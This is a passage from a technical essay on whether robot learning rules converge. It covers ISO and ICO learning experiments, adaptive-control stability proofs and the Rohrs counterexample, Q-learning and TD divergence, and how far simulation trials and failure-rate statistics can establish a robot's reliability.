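At low learning rates the two rules performed alike, and both needed fewer contacts as the rate went up. ISO failures rose roughly exponentially up to a rate of 0.0001 and then levelled off, while ICO failures stayed essentially at zero up to 0.0002. Above that, the ICO robot over-learned because its first experience changed the weights so much that the predictive reaction became unstable. Porr and Wörgötter interpret this as the point where the quantity in their criterion exceeds one. That fits the theory, although the value 0.0002 comes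 from the runs, not the formula. Each failure count covers ten runs, so a count of zero does not rule out occasional failures.

In individual runs at a learning rate of 0.000005, both rules brought the weights to very similar values. Even at this rate, the ISO weights drifted upwards between steps 3,000 and 7,000, when the robot was touching nothing and only the sound was changing, while the ICO weights did not. At a rate ten times higher, 0.00005, the ICO robot needed only two contacts to learn. Later contacts, which were almost head on, corrected a slight overshoot. In an enlarged plot covering 4,000 steps, the weights stay within a range of about 0.3 per cent of their value.

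In the ISO run at 0.00005, the robot touched the disk twice and began to drive towards it from a distance, as it should. In this set-up, negative weights make the robot approach the sound, and positive weights make it turn away. The weights started to diverge after the second contact, and after step 10,000 they drifted to positive values. The robot then avoided the disk, more strongly as the weights grew. From step 22,000 onwards there were no more contacts, so the reflex signal was zero, but the sound still changed with every movement and kept the weights growing. Porr and Wörgötter conclude that this robot would never touch the disk again.

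Anyone who had stopped the run before step 10,000 would have recorded a success. Someone who checked only the reflex signal might have done so even at the end, because the signal is zero both when the robot makes perfect head-on contact and when it stays away from the disk. Apparently, the reflex signal stabilised but the weights did not, and the robot's behaviour settled into the opposite of what the designers wanted.

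The exact reason the robot turned round is less clear. Porr and Wörgötter blame the self-correlation terms, but a weight that only multiplied itself would keep its sign, and these weights went from negative to positive. Both the contacts before step 22,000 and the terms that link the five filters to one another can change a weight's sign, so at least one of them presumably played a part.

ICO learning would not have produced this drift, but it has a related weakness. It stops whenever the reflex signal is constant. If an ICO robot ended up with weights that made it avoid the disk, it would touch nothing, so its weights would freeze and it would go on avoiding the disk.

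Porr and Wörgötter also tried three disks at once, whose overlapping sounds give a less reliable direction. The ICO robot still learned with stable weights, but the ISO robot did not at this learning rate. The ICO simulations therefore support the claim that weights come close to fixed values and that the robot then heads for the disk, but only for these arenas and learning rates, and only up to the end of each run.

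### The physical robot

The real robot used a camera to search for white disks. The bottom line of the camera image showed the floor directly ahead and supplied the reflex signal. The top line showed the floor further away and supplied the predictive signal. At first the robot drove straight ahead and turned abruptly when a disk was right in front of it. After about ten contacts, it had visibly learned to turn earlier and headed for a disk from about 50 cm away. After about 15 contacts, its success rate was around 90 per cent when the camera could see the disk.

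The real robot learned more slowly than the simulated one, which at its best needed one or two contacts. Porr and Wörgötter had set the learning rate as high as they could, since at higher rates the system began to diverge. They distinguish this practical limit from the limit in their criterion. A real robot can learn the wrong behaviour from a single misleading experience, and a high learning rate increases the effect of that experience.

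Many of the robot's experiences were misleading. The robot had inertia, its motors were imperfect and its camera was noisy, so the reflex signal was never quite zero. In a corner, the robot could find a disk and immediately afterwards bump into a wall. Retracting from the wall changed the reflex signal, so the robot learned from a movement unrelated to the disk. A human operator, who is not represented in the equations, threw the disks in front of the robot, and a late throw changed the interval between the predictive and reflex signals.

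As a result, the weights changed throughout the experiment, which lasted 8 minutes and 46 seconds in the run that the paper plots. They oscillated around what Porr and Wörgötter call their best value, and the robot could run for a few hours without divergence. The weights did not converge, so the experiment supports only the weaker claim that, during the observed runs, they stayed near a value and the robot's behaviour remained good while they changed.

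The simple convergence argument does not predict this, because its condition never held. A correction that works through the environment probably kept the weights in place. If a stray signal makes the robot learn to turn too sharply to the left, it enters the next disk off centre, and the reflex signal then pushes the weight back. Porr and Wörgötter had already described this kind of correction for ISO learning in 2003, citing the analysis in *ISO Learning Approximates a Solution to the Inverse-Controller Problem*. The correction depends on new contacts and on a reflex signal that points in the right direction each time. A disk next to a wall can make the signal point in the wrong direction. On this robot, such errors were apparently rare or small enough for later contacts to undo them.

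### Making the weights stop

Porr and Wörgötter got the weights to stop changing in another experiment, in which a motor held a mechanical arm at a set angle while a smaller arm pushed against it. They treated any deviation of less than one degree as zero. Without this threshold, noise in the position sensor would have kept the weights changing. The arm learned to counter the push in about four trials, and its weights stabilised.

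They left the threshold out when they applied the rule to a heated water container. A second heater switched on from time to time, and the controller had to learn to compensate before the temperature rose. In one set-up it compensated for the heat spike after a single trial, but took much longer to remove the dip in temperature that followed. The weights kept drifting slightly around their equilibrium, like those of the food-seeking robot. ISO learning did worse on this task, with a learning rate more than 1,000 times lower. Its weights drifted much more, and the paper shows the best of its 20 runs.

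With a threshold, a noisy machine can meet the condition of the simple convergence argument, because the reflex signal no longer has to vanish as long as it eventually stays within the margin. But the rule also stops correcting real errors of less than a degree. If the motor wears and the arm begins to settle half a degree off, the weights won't change to correct the error.

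## Convergence theorems for other learning rules, and when their conditions fail

The weights of an ICO learner cannot change while its filtered reflex signal is constant. Most other learning rules have no such stopping point, so a convergence proof has to show in some other way that the changes die out. Mathematicians mostly use two tools for this. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that every step reduces until the system comes to rest. Stochastic approximation theory shows when the noise in learning signals averages out.

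### A quantity that every step reduces

Suppose the right turning command is 0.9 times the range-finder signal u, and after every step the robot finds out how far its own command, wu, was from the right one. A standard rule changes the weight by the error times the signal, scaled by a learning rate a:

w ← w + au(0.9u − wu)

If d is the distance w − 0.9, each step turns d into (1 − au²)d. V = d² can serve as the Lyapunov function because it falls at every step where au² lies between 0 and 2. With a = 0.5 and u = 1, the distance halves at each step. With a = 2.5 and the same u, the proof fails because au² exceeds 2, and the weight overshoots so far that the distance grows by half at each step.

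V can also fall for ever without approaching zero. Suppose the signal fades, so that u is 1/*n* at step *n*. With a = 0.5, every step still reduces V, but the weight never covers more than about 64 per cent of the distance to 0.9.

Engineers rule this out with a condition called persistent excitation. For this rule, the condition requires the sum of u² over every stretch of, say, 1,000 steps to be at least some fixed positive amount. If au² never exceeds 1, the weight's distance from 0.9 then shrinks by at least a fixed factor in each stretch, so the weight converges to 0.9. The condition holds only if the robot keeps coming within range of obstacles.

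### Controllers with stability proofs

Aircraft designers needed self-adjusting controllers long before roboticists did. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the work to autopilots of the 1950s. An autopilot with fixed settings suited only a small part of a fast aircraft's range of flight conditions. An adaptive controller compares the aircraft's response with that of a reference model and changes its own parameters, which correspond to a robot's weights, to reduce the difference.

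An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, moved each parameter in the direction that reduced the squared error. It could make the system unstable, especially when the adjustment lagged well behind the measured error. Researchers then began to derive the learning rule from a Lyapunov function instead.

A case with one parameter shows how. Let e be the error, p the distance of the parameter from its right value, and s the signal that the parameter multiplies. Suppose that a wrong parameter affects the error immediately and that the error otherwise dies away:

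e′ = −e + ps

Take V = e² + p². Its rate of change is

V′ = −2e² + 2p(es + p′)

The designer can choose p′, because it is the learning rule. Choosing p′ = −es cancels the second term and leaves V′ = −2e², which is never positive. V therefore never rises, so the error and the parameter both stay bounded, and if the signal is also bounded, the error converges to zero. The parameter may not reach its correct value, because V stops falling when the error is zero.

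The cancellation depends on the equation for e′. If a motor takes a moment to respond, a wrong parameter affects the error only after a delay, and the two terms no longer cancel.

### The Rohrs counterexample

By the end of the 1970s, several groups had proved that their adaptive controllers were stable from any starting state. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) point out in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that all these proofs assume the designer knows the system's relative degree, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between a command and the output. Every physical system has further, faster lags that the designer leaves out of the model, as well as disturbances such as mains hum.

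They tested one of the controllers on a simulated system. The system's main part had a time constant of one second and doubled any constant input. Its output passed through a second, well-damped part, which was about 15 times as fast and was left out of the controller's design. The controller multiplied the command by one parameter, k, and the measured output by another, m. These started at k = 1.14 and m = −0.65, values at which the whole system, including the fast part, was stable.

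| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | none | no instability observed |
| constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| constant 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | slow drift, then unstable |
| 0 | constant 3.0 | slow drift, then unstable |

At 16.1 radians per second, about two and a half cycles a second, the system's output lags half a cycle behind the controller's signal. Corrections at that frequency arrive so late that they add to the error, and the oscillation grows.

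The slow drift is more troubling because it can happen at any frequency. The learning rule multiplies the error by a measured signal, and the disturbance is present in both. A squared sine wave is never negative and averages one half, so the parameter keeps moving in one direction. The self-correlation term in Hebbian learning causes growth similarly. In the run with a disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output seemed to settle into a steady oscillation while m drifted away. An engineer watching the output for the first five minutes would probably have called it stable, but the system became unstable after about nine minutes.

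The output looked fine for so long because, when the command is constant, the output matches it whenever k + m = 0.5. Both k = 1.5, m = −1 and k = 20.5, m = −20 satisfy this, and both are stable in the simplified model, where any negative m is stable. With the fast part included, the system becomes unstable once m drops below about −17. So the parameters can drift a long way along the line k + m = 0.5 with little visible effect until they cross that limit.

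Smaller disturbances only delay the failure. According to Rohrs and colleagues, the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output. Reducing that disturbance to a tenth would increase the time to instability from nine minutes to about 15 hours.

The stability theorems were correct, but this system did not satisfy their assumptions. In a 1983 report with the same title, Rohrs and colleagues had concluded that the physical system "will eventually become unstable" under such controllers. In the 1985 paper, they limited the warning to the algorithms as published and described instability as "likely" when these are used on systems with unmodelled dynamics.

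### The replies

Karl Johan Åström, a Swedish control theorist, replied in a commentary printed straight after the paper by Rohrs and colleagues. He attributed the problem to the constant command, which provides enough information to determine only one parameter, while this controller was adjusting two. The parameters could therefore end up anywhere on a curve and drift along it. A sinusoidal command determines both, and if it is slow enough and large enough, the fast part does no harm. For cases where the engineer cannot choose the command, Åström suggested monitoring the excitation and, when it is too weak, either adding small test signals or switching the adaptation off.

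Rohrs and colleagues accepted that enough excitation gives a controller some tolerance to modelling errors and disturbances, but warned that this tolerance may be extremely small. The excitation also has to be at low frequencies. The command that destabilised their system was exciting enough by the usual measure, but its frequency, 16.1 radians per second, was too high.

Persistent excitation is a hard requirement for a learning robot to meet, because a robot that steers well triggers fewer of the signals it learns from. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe an early version of this problem, which Feldbaum called dual control in 1960. A controller has to probe the system to learn about it and also act cautiously to keep it stable, but doing too much of either interferes with the other.

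Another group of replies changed the learning rule. One change is a dead zone, like the one-degree threshold on Porr and Wörgötter's mechanical arm. Leakage adds a constant pull towards zero, so a steady push can move a parameter only a limited distance. A cap keeps parameters within a chosen range. Like the threshold, leakage and caps have drawbacks. Leakage pulls a parameter away from its value even when that value is correct. A cap has to lie inside the stable range, and in the Rohrs example the limit of that range, −17, depends on the part of the system that the designer did not model. Nguyen, of NASA's Ames Research Center, revisited the example with another modified rule and found that the strength of the modification also has a limit, which depends on the nature of the uncertainty.

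Without enough excitation, a system can behave well for a long time while its parameters drift, then swing wildly for a moment and settle again because the swing supplies the missing information. Engineers call this bursting. Tsakalis (1997), in *Bursting Scenaria in Adaptive Algorithms*, constructs such a case for a wide class of algorithms and uses it to derive a limit on how good their worst-case performance can be. If a robot had a burst every few weeks, the claim that it eventually stops colliding could be false, even though nearly every test would go well.

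In *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution*, Anderson (2005) considers practitioners' distrust of adaptive control warranted, but also explains the failures and offers remedies. He writes that the Rohrs example "attempted to disqualify all adaptive control algorithms". That conclusion seems too strong, since the remedies work under their own assumptions. However, Altın and Barton later found the same lack of robustness in adaptive iterative learning control, where a machine repeats one task and learns between repetitions, so researchers in at least one neighbouring field had not yet learned the lesson.

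### Learning from noisy signals

Now suppose the robot never finds out the right weight exactly. At step *n* it gets a reading x that averages 0.9 but scatters around it with a standard deviation of 0.2, and it moves part of the way towards that reading:

w ← w + a(x − w)

If the step size a stays at 0.1, each new reading moves the weight by a tenth of the gap, so noise in the readings never stops shifting the weight. In the long run, the weight scatters around 0.9 with a variance of a/(2 − a) times the variance of the readings, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.046. The simplified robot needs a weight of at least 0.8 to miss the walls, and normally distributed noise would put the weight below that about 1.5 per cent of the time. With a step size of 0.01, the standard deviation drops to about 0.014 and the weight is practically never below 0.8, but the robot takes about ten times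 as long to learn.

With a constant step size, the weight therefore usually only gets close to a value. The exception is a rule whose updates become zero at the right weight, as in ICO learning when the robot no longer triggers its reflex.

For the weight to converge, the step sizes have to shrink at the right speed. Stochastic approximation theory requires their sum to be infinite and the sum of their squares to be finite. The steps 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions, and with these steps w is the average of all readings so far.

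Because the steps have an infinite sum, the weight can get to 0.9 from wherever it starts. If the steps were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they would add up to only 1, and about 29 per cent of the initial distance would remain for ever. Each step also adds noise with a variance proportional to the square of the step size, so if the squares have a finite sum, the total noise still to come shrinks towards zero. Annaswamy and Fradkov credit Yakov Tsypkin with using this theory in the 1960s as a common framework for adaptive and learning systems.

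Step sizes that shrink over time make a robot slow to adapt later. Suppose it has averaged readings for a month when a worn motor changes the correct weight from 0.9 to 1. The robot then needs another month to get halfway to the new value. An engineer who expects wear may prefer a constant step size and accept the resulting scatter in the weight.

### Q-learning with a table

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a learning rule for robots that receive rewards. The robot keeps a table with one number for each combination of situation and action. That number estimates the total future reward after taking the action there, and each step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor g below 1. After taking an action, the robot receives a reward r, finds itself in a new situation, and updates the entry for what it just did:

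entry ← (1 − a) × entry + a × (r + g × largest entry for the new situation)

*An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) attributes the convergence proof for tabular Q-learning to Watkins and Dayan (1992). Every entry in the table converges to its correct value with probability one if the table is finite, the rewards are bounded, and three further conditions hold.

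The proof combines the two tools. If no entry is off by more than 10, the largest entry for the next situation is off by at most 10, and multiplying by g = 0.9 reduces this to 9. On average, updates therefore pull every entry to within 9 of its correct value, then to within 8.1, and so on. The largest error in the table serves as a Lyapunov function, while the shrinking steps average out the chance variation in rewards and next situations.

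For a robot, the three conditions mean the following:

- **The robot tries every action in every situation infinitely often.** If one situation is "wall 5 cm ahead" and one action is "full speed ahead", it has to keep trying that combination. While its table converges, it goes on hitting walls for ever, so FG(no contact) is false. Trying the action ever more rarely spaces the collisions out but does not end them.
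- **The environment is fixed.** The same action in the same situation must always lead to the same next situations with the same probabilities. A worn motor or a moved table breaks this condition. So does a sensor that cannot tell 5 cm from 14 cm, because the robot then treats two places with different outcomes as one situation.
- **The step sizes for each entry shrink** in the way that stochastic approximation requires.

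The engineer can eventually stop the exploration and have the robot always choose the action with the largest entry. But the theorem gives no time by which the table will be good enough, so she cannot use it to check whether the table is good enough when she stops. For a robot with three touch switches, two range finders that each distinguish ten distances, and five actions, the table has 4,000 entries. If each entry needed 1,000 tries and the robot acted ten times a second, learning would take at least 111 hours.

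### When situations share a weight

A table of estimates is no use to a robot with a camera, because almost every image is new. The robot has to calculate its estimates from a formula with weights, so that what it learns in one situation carries over to others. But sharing weights across situations can prevent convergence. *Feature-Based Methods for Large Scale Dynamic Programming* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1996) gives a well-known example with two situations and a single weight.

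Say the range finder reads 1 in situation A and 2 in situation B, and the robot estimates the future reward as w times the reading, so w for A and 2w for B. A always leads to B, and the reward is always zero. The correct weight is therefore 0. If the robot updates only in A, the rule is

w ← w + a(g × 2w − w) = w × (1 + a(2g − 1))

With a = 0.1 and g = 0.9, every update multiplies w by 1.08. After 100 updates, w is about 2,200 times its starting value.

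Each update moves the estimate for A towards its target, which is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, but raising w raises the target by more than it raises the estimate. Shrinking the steps does not help. With step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the weight still grows without limit, and after *n* updates it is roughly proportional to *n* to the power 0.8. It diverges because the step sizes have an infinite sum, which is the same property that lets a table reach its correct values.

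Adding updates in B does not by itself prevent divergence. Suppose B leads back to itself, still with zero reward. An update in B multiplies the weight by 0.96, so one update in each situation multiplies it by about 1.04, and the weight still diverges. With three updates in B for every one in A, each set of four updates multiplies the weight by about 0.96, and it shrinks to zero. A robot that learned while moving through these situations would pass through A once and then stay in B, so its weight would converge.

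Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning*, studied temporal-difference (TD) learning, the family that includes Q-learning, with estimates that are weighted sums of signals. They proved that, for a fixed way of driving, the weights converge if the robot updates its estimate for each situation as often as that situation occurs in the long run. If the updates follow some other distribution, the weights can diverge. An engineer who trains the robot on last Monday's recordings, or only on the interesting moments, may therefore lose the guarantee.

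Q-learning often falls outside this theorem even while the robot drives, because it estimates the value of the best actions while exploring others. Wiering (2004) describes how this can go wrong when situations share parameters. A robot that explores may stay in one situation for a while and keep updating towards its largest estimate there, and each update raises that estimate further. Divergence can also occur without exploration. *The Divergence of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Value-Iteration and Function Approximation* (Fairbank and Alonso, 2012) gives examples in which the learner diverges despite always taking the action it currently rates best. Hanna, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, notes in lecture slides that there are in general no convergence or even stability results for Q-learning and similar simple methods with shared parameters. He suggests, with a question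 mark, that they may be all right if the robot's behaviour stays close to the behaviour it is evaluating.

Neural networks make proofs harder still, because their output is not a weighted sum of fixed signals. Many convergence proofs for networks get close to that case by assuming so many units that no weight needs to move far from its starting value. Some also assume that the learning rule resets any weights that leave a fixed region, and that the data come from a fixed distribution. In a closed loop, that distribution changes as the robot learns, so a proof that assumes it is fixed does not apply.

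### Hebbian learning as TD learning

Some guarantees for TD learning carry over to relatives of ISO learning. Kolodziejski, Porr and Wörgötter (2009), in *On the Asymptotic Equivalence Between Differential Hebbian and Temporal Difference Learning*, added a third factor to the ISO rule, a gate that is 1 for a short time around each change of situation and 0 otherwise. Each situation has its own signal and weight. When the robot passes through the situations in order, the weight for situation *i* changes as follows:

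wᵢ ← (1 − a)wᵢ + agwᵢ₊₁

This is the TD rule, with weights in place of estimated rewards, so the weights converge to the values that TD learning would find.

The self-correlation term cancels over a complete pulse, but the gate admits only parts of the pulse, so the term can change the weight. Suppose the gate is open while the signal rises from 0 to 0.5 and again while it falls from 1 to 0.2. The rise adds half of 0.5², or 0.125, and the fall subtracts half of 1² − 0.2², or 0.48. The weight therefore decays, which supplies the term −awᵢ. If the gate is open mostly while the signal rises, the self-correlation is positive and the weight diverges. Other badly timed gates make neighbouring weights oscillate.

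The proof assumes that learning is very slow compared with the signals. Kolodziejski and colleagues note that convergence is not guaranteed when several situations share weights.

### Chains of learning units

An engineer might also want to connect several learning units, each with its own convergence argument. Kulvicius, Porr and Wörgötter (2007), in *Chained learning architectures in a simple closed-loop behavioural context*, did this with ICO learning on an 18 cm wide robot that follows a painted line. When the line reaches a field near the bottom of the camera image, the robot turns sharply by reflex. A single ICO unit learned to turn earlier, using a field higher up. On a two-metre track of medium difficulty, it learned this after three reflexes, and its weights then stopped changing.

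In the simplest chain, unit 1 learns to anticipate the reflex. Its output then serves as the reflex signal for unit 2, which learns from a field still higher in the image. On the robot, unit 1's weights stopped changing after about 150 camera frames, when the original reflex signal stopped. Unit 2's weights took longer to settle because unit 1 was still producing output. In the second trial, the robot no longer triggered the original reflex.

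A proof that the chain stabilises has to deal with both units and the track together. If the original reflex stays silent permanently, unit 1's weights stop changing, and if unit 1's output then also stays silent, so do unit 2's. But while unit 2 is still learning, it changes the steering, which may trigger the original reflex again and restart learning in unit 1. Kulvicius and colleagues showed by experiment, not by proof, that chains can be stable.

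Even a single unit can start learning again after a period without reflexes. On a winding track of about 14.5 metres, the robot triggered three reflexes at the start and then none until it reached a crossing, where it turned right and triggered two more.

Kulvicius and colleagues simulated each design 1,000 times for each spread of starting angles. The single unit succeeded in 92 to 99 per cent of runs and the simple chain in 86 to 96 per cent. A "honeycomb" chain, in which a third unit combines two others, succeeded in 71 to 94 per cent on the gentler tracks but in fewer than 10 per cent on a track with a right-angled bend. Both chains did better than the single unit when the earliest warning came long before the reflex. In 500 runs of such a task, the single unit succeeded in 57 per cent, the simple chain in 87 per cent and the honeycomb in 92 per cent.

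A run counted as a success if the robot followed the track closely, finished learning within 20 trials, and completed three trials in a row without a reflex after its weights had stopped changing. A run could therefore count as a success even if the robot would have triggered its reflex again on the next trial.

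## What simulation runs can establish

Kulvicius and colleagues had no convergence proof for their chains of learning units, but they could still simulate each design a thousand times. Simulation also works for robots much more complicated than a line follower. In *Biologically-inspired adaptive obstacle negotiation behavior of hexapod robots*, Goldschmidt, Wörgötter and Manoonpong (2014) applied ICO learning to AMOS II, a walking robot with six legs, 19 motors and a joint in the middle of its body. They simulated it with a physics engine, a program that computes how solid bodies move and collide. A proof about this robot would probably require a far simpler description of its walking, which might leave out something the legs actually do.

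A simulator can also run the robot's own control software, however large, without anyone translating it into a formal model. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) points out that statistical methods only require a system that engineers can execute. The methods therefore also cover systems with infinitely many states. Separate computers can work on separate runs.

A single simulated collision disproves the claim that the simulated robot never collides, and the recording shows how the collision happened. Simulation also shows how often the robot collides. An attempt to prove that a robot never collides fails whether it hits a wall on every second drive or once in a million drives, a difference that would matter a great deal to a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners.

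### From clean runs to a failure rate

If each simulated ten-minute drive independently has the same probability *p* of a collision, the probability that *n* drives are all collision-free is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 1 per cent, 300 drives will all be collision-free only about 4.9 per cent of the time. So an engineer who sees 300 collision-free drives can say with 95 per cent confidence that the robot collides on fewer than about 1 per cent of simulated drives.

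For other numbers of drives, set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean drives the bound drops to 0.1 per cent, but no number of clean drives brings it to zero.

For small samples, the rule slightly overestimates the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate. After ten runs without a failure it gives 30 per cent, while the exact figure is 26 per cent. Porr and Wörgötter recorded no failures in each set of ten runs, so their results are compatible with a robot that fails a quarter of the time.

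The 95 per cent describes how reliably the test catches a bad robot. About one in twenty designs that collide on exactly 1 per cent of drives would pass a test of 300 drives. If the engineer tries 100 such designs and keeps those that pass, she will end up with about five bad robots, each with a clean record. She should test the design she chooses on fresh runs.

If some runs fail, she will want to estimate the rate itself. Hoeffding's bound says that the observed share of failures in *n* independent runs differs from the true rate by *d* or more with a probability of at most 2e^(−2*nd*²). Setting this to 0.05 gives

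*n* = ln 40 / (2*d*²)

For an accuracy of 0.01, or one percentage point, that comes to 18,445 runs. Ten times the accuracy requires a hundred times as many runs, about 1.8 million. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) advise against Hoeffding's bound because it is wasteful. They recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses the exact distribution of the number of failures and needs at most 9,701 runs for an accuracy of 0.01.

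None of these formulas includes the size of the robot's controller, so a robot with forty weights needs no more runs than a robot with one, although each run may take longer to compute. Daca, Henzinger and colleagues (2015), in *Faster Statistical Model Checking for Unbounded Temporal Properties*, compare this to opinion polls, whose precision depends on the number of people asked, not the country's population.

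The statistics are easy to get wrong, though. The textbook interval for a rate is the observed share *s* plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*, where *n* is the number of runs. After 300 drives without a collision, *s* is zero and so is the margin of error, which would mean that the robot is certain never to collide. Budde and colleagues surveyed the tools engineers use for this work. Ten of the tools could choose the number of runs to reach a requested accuracy, but only two of those used a method with a proven guarantee.

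Several of these tools recalculate the interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound because a lucky streak can narrow the interval too early. A test by the statistician Abraham Wald, which Legay and Delahaye describe, does allow the engineer to look at the results as they come in. Suppose she wants to decide whether the collision rate is at most 1 per cent or at least 2 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of error either way. She starts with a score of 1. After each run without a collision, she multiplies the score by 0.98/0.99, which is the probability of such a run at a 2 per cent collision rate divided by its probability at a 1 per cent rate. After each collision, she multiplies the score by 0.02/0.01, which doubles it. She accepts the robot when the score falls to 1/19 and rejects it when the score reaches 19.

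Passing the test takes about 290 runs if there are no collisions, and each collision adds about 68 more. A robot that collides on each of its first five runs fails after the fifth. If the true collision rate is between 1 and 2 per cent, the robot may pass or fail.

### Statistical model checking

Statistical model checking applies the same reasoning to formulas in temporal logic. A program simulates many runs and records whether the formula holds on each one. After enough runs, the engineer can estimate the probability that the formula holds, or test whether that probability is above some threshold.

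The program has to return a result after a finite time, which it cannot do for FG(no contact). *Dynamic Verification of SystemC with Statistical Model Checking* (2014) uses a logic whose temporal operators have time limits. In such a logic, G≤600(no contact) could mean that the robot touches nothing for the first 600 seconds. "The robot eventually stops colliding" might become "the robot touches nothing between minute 60 and minute 120", which a two-hour run can decide. This is a different claim, because a robot that touches a wall once a day for ever can satisfy it, and a robot that eventually stops colliding violates it if its last collision is in minute 90.

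Every choice in the model also needs a probability. If a person may walk through the arena, the simulator has to draw that person's path from some distribution. Legay and Delahaye warn that the method does not work for models that leave some choices without probabilities. Simulation runs therefore cannot establish that a result holds whatever the person does.

Without a time limit, the engineer needs to know something about the system's internals. Daca and colleagues give the example of a run that has been moving back and forth between two states for some time. There may be an exit that the run has not yet taken. If the exit's probability can be arbitrarily small, no number of visits to the two states rules it out, yet an endless run will eventually take it with probability one.

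They solve this by assuming that the engineer knows the smallest probability of any possible step. If that is 1 per cent and one of the two states had an exit, the chance of the run missing it 500 times in a row would be at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent. So after 500 visits to each state, she can be 99 per cent confident that the system will stay in these two states for ever.

This result is impressive but hard to use for a learning robot, because the method requires a finite number of states and repeated observations of the final ones. It might help once the weights have stopped changing, or if they keep cycling through a few values, but not while they are drifting.

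### Which runs to simulate

A failure rate measured in simulation applies only to the distribution from which the engineer drew the runs. Suppose she starts the robot at random places in a simulated flat, and 2 per cent of these are in a narrow corridor. If the robot collides in half the runs that start there and never in the others, she will measure a failure rate of about 1 per cent. If a customer keeps the charging dock near that corridor and 40 per cent of drives begin there, the customer will see a rate of 20 per cent. Both figures are correct, and more runs from the engineer's distribution would only bring her estimate closer to 1 per cent.

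For a learning robot, the distribution also has to cover the order of events. A robot that encounters a straight wall before a table leg may learn something different from one that encounters the table leg first. If every simulated robot begins in the same empty training arena, the results apply only to robots that begin the same way.

The simulator also has to be accurate. AMOS II could climb a 15 cm step in simulation, but the real robot could climb only a 13 cm one.

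### One long run is not many runs

The engineer could simulate 50 hours as 300 separate ten-minute runs, or as a single run cut into 300 ten-minute stretches. The two might provide similar evidence if the robot has a fixed controller that keeps it wandering all over the arena. But if the robot learns, all 300 stretches of the single run depend on what it learned at the beginning.

Suppose four robots in five learn a good weight in their first few minutes and never collide again, while the fifth learns a bad weight and keeps hitting walls. A single run then has an 80 per cent chance of showing no collisions after those first minutes, whether it lasts 50 hours or 5,000. Each run tests only one robot, so *n* is 1 when the formula is used to bound the share of robots that fail. One clean run therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than 95 per cent of robots fail.

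Many short runs would reveal the bad robots, but they would miss failures that take longer than a single run to appear. Suppose the simplified robot with one range finder starts with a weight of 0.9, which falls by 0.0001 a minute. It needs a weight of at least 0.8 to miss the walls, so collisions would begin after 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. No ten-minute run would include a collision, whether there were 300 runs or three million.

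By its tenth hour, a learning robot may have weights that no shorter run has reached. A fixed controller can also fail late, but for other reasons, such as a low battery. The simulated ISO robot first approached its food disk and later avoided it, so it would have passed a test that ended before its behaviour changed.

The engineer therefore needs many runs, each as long as the robot will be in service. For a service life of 1,000 hours, 300 runs come to 300,000 simulated hours. A simulator that runs 100 times faster than real time would need 125 days on one processor, or 30 hours on 100 processors, which is quite feasible for a simple robot. If none of the runs has a collision, she can bound the share of robots that collide within 1,000 hours, but the bound doesn't cover collisions after that.

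### A convergence claim based on trials

Goldschmidt and colleagues used trials to judge whether the learned weight in their six-legged robot converged. The robot learns to climb a step by tilting up the front of its body, and learning raises the weight that controls this tilt. Ultrasonic sensors supply the predictive signal, and the reflex signal appears when the robot gets very close to the step. Whenever the robot tilts too weakly and hits the step, the program returns it to its starting point to try again.

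They treated the weight as converged when it had not changed for 900 seconds. With an 8 cm step and a slow gait, convergence took about 7,500 seconds. They then tried 15 step heights and six gaits, with 20 trials for each combination, or 1,800 trials in all.

For some combinations of high steps and fast gaits, the weight did not converge. When the robot tilted its body, it became unsteady, which triggered the reflex signal at random. The convergence argument for ICO learning requires the reflex signal to stop. The detailed physics simulation revealed conditions in which it does not, whereas someone working from equations would have had to anticipate the unsteadiness.

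The positive results are harder to interpret. Even if all 20 trials for one combination converged, up to 14 per cent of further trials might not, by the same calculation as for clean drives. The 900-second criterion, which Goldschmidt and colleagues consider very conservative, is also a problem. If stray reflex signals kept arriving at random forever, once every 300 seconds on average, only about 5 per cent of the gaps between them would be longer than 900 seconds. But a trial continues until such a gap occurs, which would take about 95 minutes on average. Given enough time, every trial would therefore be recorded as converged, even though the signals never stopped.

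The trial stopped because those 900 seconds were quiet, so the rule of three doesn't apply to them. A better test would be to wait for the weight to settle and then monitor it for a further fixed period.

Stray signals also do lasting damage on this robot because the weight can rise but never fall. Goldschmidt and colleagues let it respond only to increases in the reflex signal. When they multiplied the learned weights by five, the highest step the simulated robot could climb in its slow gait dropped from 15 cm to 13 cm. They found that stray signals had little effect in the more stable gaits, so it is plausible that the weights settled there, though the trials don't prove it.

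### Counting miles

The same formulas apply to trials with physical machines. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are reliable. Their benchmark was human driving in the United States, which in 2013 resulted in 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the test has to show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for reported injuries |
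|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million |

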